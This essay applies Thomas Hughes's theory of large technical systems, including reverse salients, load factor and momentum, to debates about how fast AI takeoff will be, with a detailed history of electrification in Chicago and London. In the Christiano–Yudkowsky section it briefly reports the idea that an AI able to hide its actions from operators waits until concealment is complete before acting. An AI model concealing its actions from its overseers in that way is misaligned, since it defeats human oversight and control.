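# Large technical systems theory and the abruptness of AI takeoff

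## Hughes's theory of large technical systems and the question of AI takeoff

Historians of technology use large technical systems theory to study the whole network of machines, firms, laws and people behind a technology such as electric power, whereas older histories followed single inventions. The American historian Thomas P. Hughes set out the theory in *Networks of Power* (1983), which compares how Chicago, Berlin and London built their electricity supply between 1880 and 1930.

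AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or begins to transform the economy. People who study the risks of AI have long disagreed about how long it will last and whether it will include sudden jumps. Few writers have connected this debate to Hughes's theory, although Simone Vannuccini and Ekaterina Prytkova, and separately Ethan Mollick, have described AI in his terms. The theory is relevant because Hughes argued that a large technology advances unevenly, with its most backward part limiting the whole. If frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) grows like this, fixing one part might allow a lot of progress at once, or it might only expose the next part that is behind.

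### What belongs to a system

Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, concede that scholars have never agreed on a definition of a large technical system, and list attributes instead. Such a system mixes technical and social parts, requires a lot of space and capital, coordinates its parts towards some task, varies in form from place to place, and resists change once mature. Their example of an electricity system includes coal mines, power plants and transmission lines, as well as lenders, regulators, technical universities and household customers.

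In *Technological Momentum* (1994), Hughes counted whatever a system's operators control as part of the system and everything else as its environment. His example is the Electric Bond and Share Company, a holding company that General Electric set up in 1905 to own shares in local utilities. Its managers recommended new construction, its engineers carried out the work, and the company sold the stocks and bonds that paid for it, while General Electric learned what equipment the utilities would need. State regulators were part of the system if the company greatly influenced them and part of the environment if it did not. Even in this case, Hughes doubted that anyone controlled the whole system. Control seemed to come from a consensus among the holding company, General Electric and the utilities, so knowing who headed the organisation would have been a poor guide to who could have halted the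 system.

Hughes divided the life of a system into phases, each named after its dominant activity. Fandom's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, a reader's notes with extracts from a 1987 essay by Hughes, gives the sequence as invention, development, innovation, transfer, and then growth, competition and consolidation.

- Invention starts a new system, as when Thomas Edison set out to invent electric lighting as a whole and not only a bulb.
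- In development, inventors give the device the economic and political features that it needs in order to survive in use. Engineers and physicists on the Manhattan Project, for instance, disagreed about whether gas or liquid should cool the plutonium reactors, and their professional backgrounds shaped the positions they took.
- Innovation adds the factories, sales offices and repair shops.
- Transfer carries the system to another place, where it usually needs adapting: the narrow, deep steamboats of the Hudson River did badly on the shallow Mississippi, and by 1818 broad local designs had superseded them.
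- Growth and consolidation join neighbouring systems together, which the Electric Bond and Share Company did with high-voltage lines.

The phases overlap and sometimes run backwards. Sovacool and colleagues add reconfiguration, contestation and decline for systems that have passed their peak. They also warn that theories of this kind may give too much weight to successful coordination from the top and too little to conflict and failure. The criticism is fair, because the literature focuses mainly on people who succeeded.

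Those characters are the system builders, the people or organisations that join technical, financial and political parts into one working system. The inventor Elmer Sperry is an example. Hughes (1991) relates in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* that few established manufacturers would give up a product line in which they had invested money and skill, so Sperry repeatedly had to create a company along with the device.

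### Reverse salients and critical problems

A reverse salient is a part of a growing system that has fallen behind the others and holds the whole system back. Sperry's best-known invention, the gyrocompass, was a response to one. During the nineteenth century, steam engines replaced sails on ships, iron hulls replaced wooden ones, and electric motors and lamps came aboard. The iron and the motors produced magnetic fields that made the ship's compass inaccurate. Better guns then made the error more serious, because a small mistake in bearing causes a wider miss at longer range. The compass was the same instrument that had guided wooden ships, but changes to the rest of the ship had left it behind. By the eve of the First World War, several inventors, including Sperry, had introduced the gyrocompass, which depends on the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetism.

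Hughes took the term "reverse salient" from a college lecture on the battle of Verdun, where it described a deep German bulge into the French line, on which the French then had to concentrate their effort. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1985 interview in American Heritage, he said he preferred it to "bottleneck", which he called "too rigid, too simple". A part of a system is a reverse salient only because it lags behind the other parts, which themselves advance unevenly. Hughes gave the example of the Apple Macintosh, then new, which Apple had pushed ahead of the available software, so that the software lagged even though it had not become any worse.

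If a part is a reverse salient only because it lags behind other parts, each improvement is liable to turn another part into the next reverse salient. Hughes built his model of technical change on this cascade. Deliberate changes in some components cause unintended malfunctions in others, and inventors stay busy for as long as the changes continue. This seems to be a reason to expect steady progress through many repairs, with no single decisive one. The model gives a different result when one part lags far behind all the others. Writers on AI call this an overhang, meaning a stock of resources already in place that can't be used because one part is missing.

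Before engineers can repair a reverse salient, they have to turn it into a critical problem, a definite problem that they or managers can solve. *The Social Construction*, an outline of the theory, gives Edison's lamp as an example. Electric light could not compete with gas on price, but that commercial complaint gave engineers nothing to work on. Edison restated it as a search for a filament that would give plenty of light from a small current, which would need less copper in the wires. Hughes wrote in the 1987 essay that when nobody can correct a reverse salient inside the existing system, the problem becomes a radical one, and its solution may bring in a new system that competes with the old.

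Systems also grow for a financial reason, which is to use costly equipment more fully. The load factor measures this use as average output divided by maximum output over a period. A power station whose output peaks at 100 megawatts and averages 30 over the year has a load factor of 30 per cent, so its owners have paid for the whole plant but on average use less than a third of it. Adding customers who want power at different hours raises the load factor, and the essay *Momentum* attributes the spread of giant grids across continents to this effect. Chicago's consolidated supply had a high load factor and low costs, while London's scores of separate utilities had low load factors and high costs.

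Hughes used the term "technological style" for differences between systems that come from law, geography and culture, such as those between London's and Chicago's, whose engineers were equally capable. Cars are a simpler example. European cars of the 1950s were small because their owners, unlike Americans, paid a horsepower tax and high petrol prices.

### Momentum

A system gains momentum, or resistance to redirection, as capital, skills, institutions and interests gather around it. Hughes's most detailed case is the German chemical firm BASF. During the First World War, it built very expensive high-pressure plants to make nitrogen compounds for fertiliser and explosives. After the war, the firm had more capacity than the market could absorb, and its engineers' skills were much less useful. Its managers therefore looked for other products they could make with the same methods. They began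 with synthetic methanol in the early 1920s and then turned to making petrol from coal, the firm's largest research investment of the Weimar years. After 1933, the Nazi government contracted for large amounts of this petrol.

Hughes rejected both technological determinism, the belief that technical forces determine social and cultural changes, and social construction, the belief that social forces determine technology. He thought that society does most of the shaping while a system is young, and that the system does more of it as it grows. Even a mature system's momentum comes from people and organisations with money and careers at stake, and events can overcome it. The Great Depression broke the momentum of the Electric Bond and Share Company. After 1970, expensive petrol, imported compacts and new environmental laws together pushed American car makers towards smaller and cleaner cars, though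 a coalition of car, fuel and union interests later frustrated stricter plans in Los Angeles. People can also create momentum deliberately. Between 1945 and 1947, when many scientists expected the production of atomic bombs to end, General Leslie Groves expanded the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, brought in General Electric to run the plutonium reactors and founded national laboratories.

Path dependence, a term from economics, is close to momentum, and Sovacool and colleagues treat the two as much the same. *Momentum* defines path dependence more narrowly, to mean that once people have chosen among alternatives, they can no longer go back to the ones they rejected. Americans who chose the private car also built remote suburbs and dismantled public transport, and the dense cities that trolleys had served well ceased to exist. Path dependence in this sense explains why people can't reverse their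 choice, but not why they keep developing the system they chose. Hughes's idea of momentum does explain this, as when BASF's managers looked for new uses for their plant. The difference matters for any proposal to pause a technology, because a pause may do little harm where there is only path dependence, but many people in a system with momentum would lose by it.

### Speed, discontinuity and where a jump happens

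AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, loosely describes takeoff as AI's shift from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

AI takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous, that is, without a jump well above the earlier trend. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski down safely even though each spot on its face is only a little higher than the spot a millimetre away. The forecaster Tom Davidson predicts a fast takeoff that doesn't require a jump at any step. He expects about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly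 superhuman AI within another year.

It also helps to distinguish jumps in inputs, in capability and in effects on the world. Inputs are resources such as money or chips. AI Impacts found that many record-breaking ships and tall structures were built because somebody had the means and the wish to build big, using existing methods. Capability is what the technology can do in a test or a first demonstration. Effects on the world often trail capability by years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a new capability, but it took a whole day to carry a message of a few dozen words and failed completely after three weeks. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship.

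### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known argument about takeoff is between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano published the essay *Takeoff Speeds* in 2018, and Yudkowsky commented on it passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Such growth would still be fast. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year needs about 23 years to double. On Bostrom's scale this would be a moderate takeoff. Christiano adds that a slow takeoff means AI will have a larger impact sooner, because very powerful AI will already have changed a great deal by the time incredibly powerful AI arrives.

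Christiano argues that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI there will probably be a slightly worse one, which would itself transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military capability. Growth would then pass through 30 per cent a year before reaching anything like 3,000 per cent. The human species is the obvious counterexample, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours and have built nothing comparable. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, and a trait that nobody is optimising can change abruptly. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so he expects it to climb more smoothly. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

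Yudkowsky grants the first step and denies the second. There was indeed a nuclear pile in Chicago that was almost critical, one hour before the first critical one, and it was of little use to anybody. He gives several reasons why a near-miss in technology need not be a near-miss in results:

- Counting insights says little about performance. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, contained only a small amount of new technique beside all that earlier AI had supplied, and it broke the trend in playing strength.
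- The surroundings have thresholds. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators has reason to wait, and one that can hide everything has reason to act.
- An AI that redesigns itself has no human precedent. People have no access to their own source code and cannot make copies of themselves to experiment on.

He also draws the opposite lesson from the chimpanzee case. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping flint and outwitting other humans, but those same brains could also build nuclear plants. So there is at least one point where a small change in design produces a very broad gain in ability, whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI developers might find it too.

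Yudkowsky and Christiano also use different measures. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until a sudden catastrophe, growing at about 5 per cent a year and never at 3,000 per cent, because regulation and slow adoption keep even good AI out of the economy. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* supports him on the choice of measure, arguing that humanity could lose control of events before growth accelerates. Christiano's four-year test measures economic effects, so a failed test would not by itself show whether capability had jumped.

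Yudkowsky's remark about vaccines describes what Hughes called a reverse salient, a lagging part that holds back the whole system, though Yudkowsky doesn't use the term. He says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so designing one in an hour would change nothing. He pictures a fast takeoff as happening when an AI is strong enough to get past the last lagging part and everything else is ready. Christiano's picture is closer to how Hughes's inventors usually worked, finding whatever was holding the system back and fixing it a little at a time. Neither man provides the curve that would settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky's complaint that Christiano assumes smoothness by default has force, but Yudkowsky's own examples are scenarios that the evidence does not rule out. They show that smooth inputs can produce abrupt results. How often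 this happens is an empirical question, and past technologies offer some evidence.

### How often technologies have jumped

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on the 37 technological trends that AI Impacts examined. The unit in this research is years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a discontinuity by how many years early some progress arrived, compared with the date that the old trend would have predicted. For a quantity that had been doubling at a regular pace, the sum is:

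years early = (doubling time × number of doublings in the jump) − years since the last record

Suppose a measure of performance has doubled every ten years, and two years after the last record someone beats it eightfold. Eightfold is three doublings, or thirty years of progress at the old rate. It took two years, so it came 28 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large.

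Grace counts ten events that clearly produced a large discontinuity and another five that clearly produced a moderate one. One of the largest came from the argon flash, an explosively driven light source of the 1940s. AI Impacts (2015) equates its jump in the intensity of artificial light to roughly 1,000 years of earlier progress. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and AI Impacts (2019) describes the sample as heavily skewed for that reason. The counts can therefore serve as a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are, but not as the odds for a technology picked at random.

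The cases also show that a major technological change may not count as a discontinuity. The laser of 1960 is far more famous than the argon flash, but it was not a discontinuity in light intensity because the flash had already produced the jump. The laser did speed up progress, cutting the doubling time from about ten years to six months, where it stayed for more than fifteen years. Someone working in optics in the 1960s would have noticed an upheaval, even though there was no jump by this measure. Penicillin and the Haber process for making ammonia did not count as discontinuities either, because notable advances had come shortly before each.

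Another problem with applying the measure to AI is that it divides by the old rate of progress, so the faster a field already moves, the bigger a jump has to be to register. The eightfold gain that came 28 years early in the example above would have come just one year early if performance had been doubling annually. On that annual trend, a field needs a gain of about a thousandfold in one step to reach ten years. In a fast-moving field, a jump that measures only a few years can therefore still be large in absolute terms and leave people little time to respond.

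### Four questions for each case

Hughes's theory carries a risk of hindsight. After any advance a historian can find some part that had been lagging, just as, in Yudkowsky's jibe, someone can always look back over the record, nod wisely and point to the precursors. To be of use in judging AI, the theory needs questions that could come out either way, and the same ones for every case:

1. Was there a lagging part? The answer is strongest where people named it before anyone had repaired it.
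2. Who repaired it, and how fast? For AI this includes whether AI systems did some of the repair themselves.
3. How large was the jump in the whole system? Here inputs, capability and effects need separate answers, in years of earlier progress where a trend exists.
4. Who could have stopped it? This is a search for a control point, a place in a system where someone can observe, slow, redirect or stop it.

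The gyrocompass shows that the answers can differ within a single case. The lagging part is clear, and inventors at the time knew of it. They fixed it within a few years of one another, with money from the arms race. The effect on navies as a whole is hard to quantify because Hughes gives no trend for gunnery accuracy. No single inventor could have stopped the work. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) notes that a known reverse salient often drew independent and simultaneous solutions, and Sperry had rivals working on the same problem. The navies that paid for the work had more power over it than any of the inventors, but each navy had to worry about the others.

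## Electrification from 1882 to 1930: which changes were sudden

Hughes based his theory largely on electric power, and there are good records of what changed and when as it grew. Thomas Edison opened his first public power station, on Pearl Street in lower Manhattan, in September 1882. By 1929 Chicago's electricity company alone was installing its millionth meter. Some steps between those dates took a single summer, while others took decades.

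### Edison's direct current and the price of copper

Pearl Street began with 82 customers and 400 lamps, according to Physics World. Edison wanted to take business from gas lighting. The biography *Thomas Alva Edison* describes how he sent men through nearly a square mile of streets to count the gas jets burning at each hour until two or three in the morning. His station produced direct current, which flows in one direction, at 110 volts. The copper wiring was the most expensive part of the project, according to *Edison and Pearl Street* on ETHW, an online history of engineering.

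The wiring was expensive because a low voltage needs a large current. A line carries power equal to its voltage multiplied by its current, but it loses power as heat in proportion to the square of the current. Suppose that a street needs 11 kilowatts and that the wires out and back have a resistance of 0.1 ohm:

- At 110 volts the current is 100 amperes and the loss is 100² × 0.1 = 1,000 watts, or 9 per cent of the power delivered.
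- At 220 volts the current is 50 amperes and the loss is 50² × 0.1 = 250 watts, or about 2 per cent.
- At 11,000 volts the current is 1 ampere and the loss is a tenth of a watt.

An engineer who doubles the voltage can therefore use a quarter of the copper and lose no more than before. Distance works the other way. Wires that are twice as long need twice the cross-section to keep the loss the same, which takes four times the copper. For a fixed percentage loss, then, the copper needed is proportional to:

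power × (distance ÷ voltage)²

Edison could not raise the voltage because his lamps ran on 110 volts and he had no cheap way to lower the voltage of direct current at the customer's door. The three-wire system, which the engineer Frank Sprague refined from an English idea, partly solved this problem. It joined two generators to give 220 volts between the outer wires, with a neutral wire between them so that each lamp still received 110. The outer wires together needed a quarter as much copper as before. Adding a neutral as thick as each outer wire brought the total to three-eighths, a saving of 62.5 per cent, and a neutral with half that cross-section raised the saving to 69 per cent. Guimaraes, writing for the Edison Machine Works in 1884, gave almost the same range. By the same arithmetic, a given amount of copper per lamp could now serve about 2.7 times the area, and ETHW's *AC vs. DC*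 reports that the area grew from one square mile to three. But 220 volts also suited Sprague's larger electric motors, and as these sold, their load strained the system again.

*The Electric City* (Platt, 1991) describes how the difficulty of distributing electricity limited its early spread in Chicago. The Chicago Edison Company's first nineteen miles of underground wiring cost $197,100, more than its Adams Street power station ($113,900) and eight generators ($49,500) together. About a quarter of the electricity was lost before it reached customers' meters, and the company could not economically supply anyone more than a mile and a half from the station. Prairie Avenue, the city's most prestigious residential street, lay just outside that limit. In 1891 the company built a second power station to reach it, and the millionaires who lived there helped to pay for burying the cables. Few other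 neighbourhoods could have afforded to do so. Each new district needed its own station and was expected to bring in less income than the last, so growth could raise the cost of each unit of electricity sold.

The managers understood this before 1892, so distribution is a clear case of a lagging part that people identified before anyone had fixed it. They could not fix it with direct current. Another saving as large as the three-wire system's would have required higher-voltage lamps or still more wires, and the next growth in demand would have used up that saving too. Distribution had become what Hughes called a radical problem, and the solution came from a rival system.

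### Alternating current and the line from Lauffen

Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, which allows a transformer to change its voltage. A transformer has two coils of wire around one iron core, and the changing current in the first coil produces a voltage in the second. A steady direct current produces no voltage in the second coil. If the second coil has 160 times as many turns as the first, it gives 160 times the voltage and about one 160th of the current. With transformers at both ends, a line can carry power at thousands of volts while the lamps receive about a hundred.

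Companies using George Westinghouse's alternating-current equipment appeared in Chicago's outer districts in the late 1880s. Westinghouse had caught up with Edison by 1888, three years after starting, according to an account that Pocket republished. At first the equipment could run only incandescent lamps, because nobody had a practical alternating-current motor. Nikola Tesla's motors of 1888 changed that, and engineers again became interested in sending power over long distances.

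The most ambitious trial carried power from a waterfall at Lauffen, on the river Neckar, to an electrical exhibition in Frankfurt, 175 kilometres away. Kapp, in *The Lauffen-Frankfort Power Transmission*, dates the first transmission to 25 August 1891, when the line lit about 900 lamps. Transformers at Lauffen multiplied the generator's roughly 50 volts by 160. Three copper wires, each 4 millimetres thick, carried the current on about 3,000 poles, and transformers at Frankfurt lowered the voltage again for the lamps and a 100-horsepower motor that pumped an artificial waterfall. Staff at Frankfurt stopped the supply by lowering an iron bar onto the three wires, which melted the fuses at Lauffen. Staff at the two ends could then talk by telephone over the same line.

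*Power at Distances*, a report of the time in the Chicago newspaper the *Daily Inter Ocean*, lists the earlier records, including several that the French engineer Marcel Deprez set. Van der Ven (1892) summarises the official measurements for Lauffen in *Het overbrengen van kracht door den electrischen stroom tusschen Lauffen en Frankfort*.

| Trial | Distance | Power | Share of power delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
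| Vienna, 1873 | about 1.6 km | enough for a pump | not known |
| Near Munich, 1882 | 10 km | 3 hp | not known |
| Miesbach to Munich, 1882 | 60 km | just over 1 hp | about 28% |
| Creil to Paris, mid-1880s | 55 km | 40 hp | about 50% |
| Lauffen to Frankfurt, 1891 | 175 km | 78 to 195 hp at the turbine | 68.5 to 75.2% |

Judged by distance alone, the Lauffen line looks unremarkable. The record rose from 1.6 to 60 kilometres between 1873 and 1882, doubling every 1.7 years. It doubled only about 1.6 times in the next nine years, so by AI Impacts' method for measuring discontinuities, the Lauffen line came about six years later than the trend predicted. But a few exhibition lines are a poor basis for a trend, and the usefulness of transmission changed more than its distance. Deprez's line from Miesbach lost nearly three-quarters of its power, and his machines on the Creil line broke down at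 about 6,000 volts. The Lauffen line carried more power than the Creil line, three times as far, at about 16,000 volts, and lost between a quarter and a third of it. German History Intersections' *Electricity Exhibition in Frankfurt am Main (1891)* calls it the first successful demonstration of long-distance transmission, which is fair if success means that the machines survived and most of the power arrived. For a utility, the relevant comparison was with direct current, which could reach a mile and a half in Chicago. The Lauffen line was about seventy times as long.

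The tests also confirmed that loss in the wires rises faster than the power entering the line. When that power rose by a factor of 2.7, from 53.5 to 145.8 horsepower, the loss rose about eightfold, from 3.1 to 25.2 horsepower.

Nobody had yet shown that such a line could be profitable. The Electrical Engineer's *The Lauffen-Frankfort Transmission*, using figures from the director of one of the firms that built it, put the cost at $300 per horsepower, including $210 for the line. That figure assumed that 300 horsepower left Lauffen and none was lost on the way. In the official tests, the turbine never reached 200 horsepower and at best three-quarters of its output arrived, so the real cost was at least $600 per horsepower delivered. The Daily Inter Ocean questioned whether the method would serve ordinary industry or only "sensational displays", and suggested that it might be cheaper to use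 Niagara's power at the falls than to send it to Buffalo. The capability therefore arrived in one summer, well before it had much commercial effect.

### Converters and the pace of growth

The rotary converter, a spinning machine that turns alternating current into direct current, let utilities adopt alternating current while keeping Edison's direct-current equipment. Westinghouse used one to supply an electric railway at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. From August 1897, Chicago Edison sent alternating current at 2,300 volts from its large Harrison Street station to its smaller one on Twenty-seventh Street, where a converter fed the existing direct-current wires, so customers could keep their lamps and motors. The company turned another small generating station into a substation, which receives power from elsewhere and adapts it for the neighbourhood. The company had 22 substations by 1902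 and 33 by 1908.

The old network kept its value, so the company had no reason to scrap it all at once, and the company's growth had no sharp break when the new technology came in. The rates below come from Platt's tables for Chicago's central stations, which sold power to the public.

| Period | Growth in output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1889–1893 | 8.6-fold | 1.3 years |
| 1893–1898 | 2.2-fold | 4.5 years |
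| 1898–1902 | 2.5-fold | 3.0 years |
| 1902–1907 | 5.8-fold | 2.0 years |

The tables count output in different ways and include customers gained by buying rival firms, so only the broad pace is reliable. Output grew fastest before 1893, when the company relied on direct current. It grew slowest in the five years when the converter came into use, which were also years of economic depression. The number of customers rose more evenly, doubling roughly every four years, from 4,452 in 1893 to 10,535 in 1898 and about 84,000 in 1909. Factories as a whole took decades to switch from steam to electric motors.

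### Insull and the load factor

Samuel Insull, Edison's former secretary, took charge of Chicago Edison in July 1892, when the city had 18 central stations and 498 private plants. General Electric and Westinghouse held almost all the important patents between them, and Insull persuaded General Electric to sell generating equipment in the county only to Chicago Edison. He also bought his main rival for $2.2 million, and by 1898 he had acquired all the central stations in the business district.

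Insull expected scale to make electricity cheap, but at first the price hardly fell. The Harrison Street station, which his engineers finished in 1894, cut the coal needed for a kilowatt-hour from 10–14 pounds to 3–5. Yet the average household paid 19.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1898, against about 20 cents in 1887. Saving coal did little to lower the price because interest on borrowed capital made up about 70 per cent of the company's expenses. Much of that capital had gone into machines that stood idle for most of the day, because customers all lit their lamps in the same few evening hours.

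The solution was a meter that recorded a customer's highest demand as well as total use, invented by Arthur Wright, the manager of the municipal power station in Brighton, England. Insull heard of it in 1894 and began testing it in Chicago in 1897. He said that it "first taught us how to sell electricity", because it drew his attention to the load factor.

Chicago's load factor rose from 30 to 40 per cent between 1898 and 1908. To see what that was worth, take an invented station whose demand peaks at 10,000 kilowatts and which owes $200,000 a year in interest:

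- At a load factor of 30 per cent it sells 10,000 × 0.30 × 8,760 hours = 26.3 million kilowatt-hours, and each has to cover 0.76 cents of interest.
- At 40 per cent it sells 35.0 million, and each has to cover 0.57 cents.

The same machines sell a third more electricity, and the interest on each unit falls by a quarter, without any new invention.

The gain from mixing customers can be even larger. Suppose a row of shops peaks at 100 kilowatts in the evening and averages 25, while a workshop peaks at 100 at midday and averages 35. Served separately, they need 200 kilowatts of generating capacity in total. If each takes only 20 kilowatts at the other's peak, one 120-kilowatt station can serve both, with an average load of 60 kilowatts and a load factor of 50 per cent. Electric lifts were an extreme case because each drew heavy power for a few moments and then none. Most utilities therefore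 avoided them, but hundreds of lifts together gave Insull a steady daytime load.

Insull also used prices to change when and how much people bought. Under the new tariff, customers paid a high rate until they had covered their share of the cost of the plant that stood ready for them, and a much lower rate after that. The average household's price fell by 32 per cent in 1898. *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of Hughes's book *American Genesis*, calls the wider policy "load management". Insull sought out chemical plants, which ran all night, and sold fans, irons and refrigerators to homes. Staff in a control room kept the most efficient stations running continuously and switched in the others for the peaks, guided by the record of the same day a year earlier. After the Second World War, however, utilities sold so many air conditioners that they created a new peak in demand on summer afternoons.

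### Turbines and streetcars

Because cheaper electricity increased demand, generating capacity soon became the part of the system that lagged. Between 1898 and 1902, peak demand in Chicago grew by 154 per cent and capacity by 74 per cent. In January 1901 Insull told his directors that the company could accept no new business on the North Side. The Harrison Street station had no room for more steam engines, and its largest engine, at 5,000 horsepower, shook violently enough to strain the building.

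Insull wanted steam turbines, in which steam spins a bladed wheel directly instead of pushing pistons. European utilities were testing turbine generators of 250 to 500 kilowatts. General Electric offered him a 1,000-kilowatt unit, but he insisted on at least 5,000 kilowatts. General Electric took the risk of building it, and Insull took on the risk of making it work commercially. The turbine started on 2 October 1903. It weighed a tenth as much as the engines it replaced and spun ten times as fast.

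It was at least ten times the size of the turbines on trial in Europe, a jump in one component. The change was much smoother for the system as a whole. Chicago Edison's largest generators had grown from 400 kilowatts in 1894 to 3,500 by 1902. The turbine raised the maximum to 5,000 in 1903, and improved models raised it to 12,000 in 1907. Size doubled every two or three years from 1894 to 1907, so the turbine continued a trend that piston engines could no longer have sustained.

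Insull's output did accelerate after 1902, but much of the increase came from a change in who generated the power. Chicago's streetcar and elevated railway companies used more than three times as much electricity as all of Insull's customers, and nearly all of them generated their own. In 1902 he offered the Lake Street Elevated a rate of less than one cent per kilowatt-hour, plus an annual charge for its peak demand, if it would guarantee a load factor of at least 35 per cent. Other lines followed, and transport accounted for two-thirds of the growth in his output between 1902 and 1907. His output rose almost sixfold, while the city's total, including what the transport companies still generated for themselves, only tripled. His company's figures alone therefore make the change in the city look much more sudden than it was.

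### Regulation and the holding companies

In 1898 Insull surprised his industry by asking for regulation. He proposed that cities grant exclusive franchises, meaning sole rights to supply an area, and that public bodies set prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. The franchises would protect him from competitors who laid a second set of wires down the same street. He also wanted states rather than cities to regulate utilities, because large turbines needed more customers than one city could easily provide, and a state regulator could let a utility expand as far as the state border.

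From 1912 Insull raised money for this expansion through a holding company, Middle West Utilities. It bought control of small local utilities with cash and its own shares, and sold more shares and bonds to the public. It often linked neighbouring utilities with high-voltage lines, which raised their load factors. By the mid-1920s Insull's companies were worth nearly $3 billion and supplied about an eighth of the electricity and gas that Americans used.

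The collapse began with a struggle over ownership. In 1928 Insull noticed that a Cleveland financier, Cyrus Eaton, was buying large blocks of shares in his companies. Insull set up an investment trust to hold a controlling stake, and in 1930 this trust and a second one bought Eaton out for $56 million. Chicago's banks could not lend enough, so Insull borrowed from New York and pledged the trusts' shares as security. He had to pledge more if the shares fell, and they fell sharply in 1931. By mid-December the lenders held everything the trusts owned. Middle West went into receivership in April 1932, and in June Insull resigned from more than sixty companies. Juries later acquitted him of fraud and other charges. The collapse was the most abrupt event in this history, since in about six months Insull lost control of a system he had built over forty years.

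### London's local boundaries

London had the same technology available but developed very differently. Early in the twentieth century, by Hughes's count, it had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations. They ran 49 types of supply system at 10 different frequencies (the number of cycles the current completes each second). A Londoner might use one kind of electricity to make toast, another to light an office and a third to read at home. The average station had a capacity of a little over 5,000 kilowatts, about a third that of a single turbine at Insull's Quarry Street station.

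The cause was political. From 1882 Parliament passed a series of laws that kept electricity supply within the boundaries of parishes, vestries and counties. The British valued their local governments, which could regulate or buy a utility only if it stayed inside their borders. The engineers' professional body objected to limits "mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin" and wanted economics alone to determine the boundaries.

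Chicago's electricity supply was also fragmented in 1892, but Insull could buy neighbouring companies and connect their systems, which London managers could not do. Ignorance does not explain this difference well, because the meter Insull used to set his prices came from an English municipal power station. In the 1920s the British government asked Insull to preside over planning a national grid.

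### Who could have stopped it

Chicago's city council had more effect on utilities when it set physical conditions than when it granted franchises. Its members often used franchises to extract money. In 1897 they created a company on paper, gave it a fifty-year franchise and threatened to let it compete with Insull unless he bought it at a high price. But Insull held the rights to the essential equipment, so the franchise was worth little to anyone else, and he got it for a nominal sum. No utility could avoid the council's rule that wires in the business district must run underground, which made the network there far more expensive.

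Price regulation came late and did little to restrain Insull. In 1905 Chicagoans elected a mayor, Edward Dunne, who wanted public ownership of the streetcars and strict control of other utilities. By then Insull had years of statistics from his demand meters and had won over business leaders, engineers and journalists. The city approved his rate structure and accepted his calculations when it set maximum prices for lighting. London's local authorities had much more power, because the law stopped any utility from growing beyond their reach. They used that power to keep supply local, so Londoners paid more for electricity.

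Financiers had power over Insull at the start of his time in Chicago and again at the end. He took the job there only after the directors had promised him enough capital, and the merchant Marshall Field lent him $250,000 to buy shares. While profits grew and lenders competed for his bonds, financiers had little reason to interfere. When he could not repay them in 1932, they removed him. But the bankers did not want to shut down power stations that still earned money, and *The System Must Be First* notes that every gas and electric utility he had managed survived his fall and the Depression.

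## When repairing a lagging part produces a jump

Each time Chicago's electricity company repaired a lagging part, another soon held it back. For instance, after alternating current solved the problem of distance, the company ran short of generators. Simple arithmetic shows when a repair only moves the limit to another part and when it releases a lot of progress at once.

### The weakest part sets the limit

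Suppose that a system needs several parts in fixed proportions, so that it can do only as much as its weakest part allows:

output = the smallest of the parts

If three parts can support 100, 40 and 50 units of output, the system produces 40. If engineers raise the weakest part from 40 to 200, the system still produces only 50, because the part at 50 is now the limit. If the other two parts could both support 100, the same repair would raise output to 100. The size of the jump therefore depends on the gap between the weakest part and the next weakest. Any improvement beyond that gap has no effect on output until somebody repairs the next part too.

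The overhang is the idle capacity in the stronger parts. In the second case, each of the other parts had 60 units to spare before the repair. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) describes an overhang in AI. By the early 2010s the world had huge stores of images, audio and video that software could not interpret cheaply. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on raw examples, made these stores useful. For example, developers could train diagnostic software on old medical scans.

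How long a repair takes matters as much as how much it raises output. Suppose output had been doubling every two years. A 2.5-fold rise is 1.3 doublings, or about 2.6 years of progress at the old rate. If engineers finish the repair a month after the last record, that progress comes about two and a half years early. If they need three years, and output stays flat while they work, the system ends up about four months behind its old trend.

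A long stall can make a repair look more dramatic than it is. Suppose all the parts of a system are level and doubling every two years, until one stalls for six years and holds output flat while the others keep growing. The others are now eight times ahead, and a quick repair raises output eightfold. But eightfold growth in six years matches the old pace, so by AI Impacts' method the jump is zero years ahead of the old trend. A repair puts a system ahead of that trend only if the other parts were already ahead before the stall or have since grown faster than output used to. Even so, anyone who had expected output to stay flat would face an eightfold increase within months.

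### When parts can replace one another

Few real systems are as rigid as this. Chicago Edison, for example, made up for the short reach of its wires by building a second power station. Economists describe such flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. For two inputs A and B that count equally, the usual formula is:

output = (½Aʳ + ½Bʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

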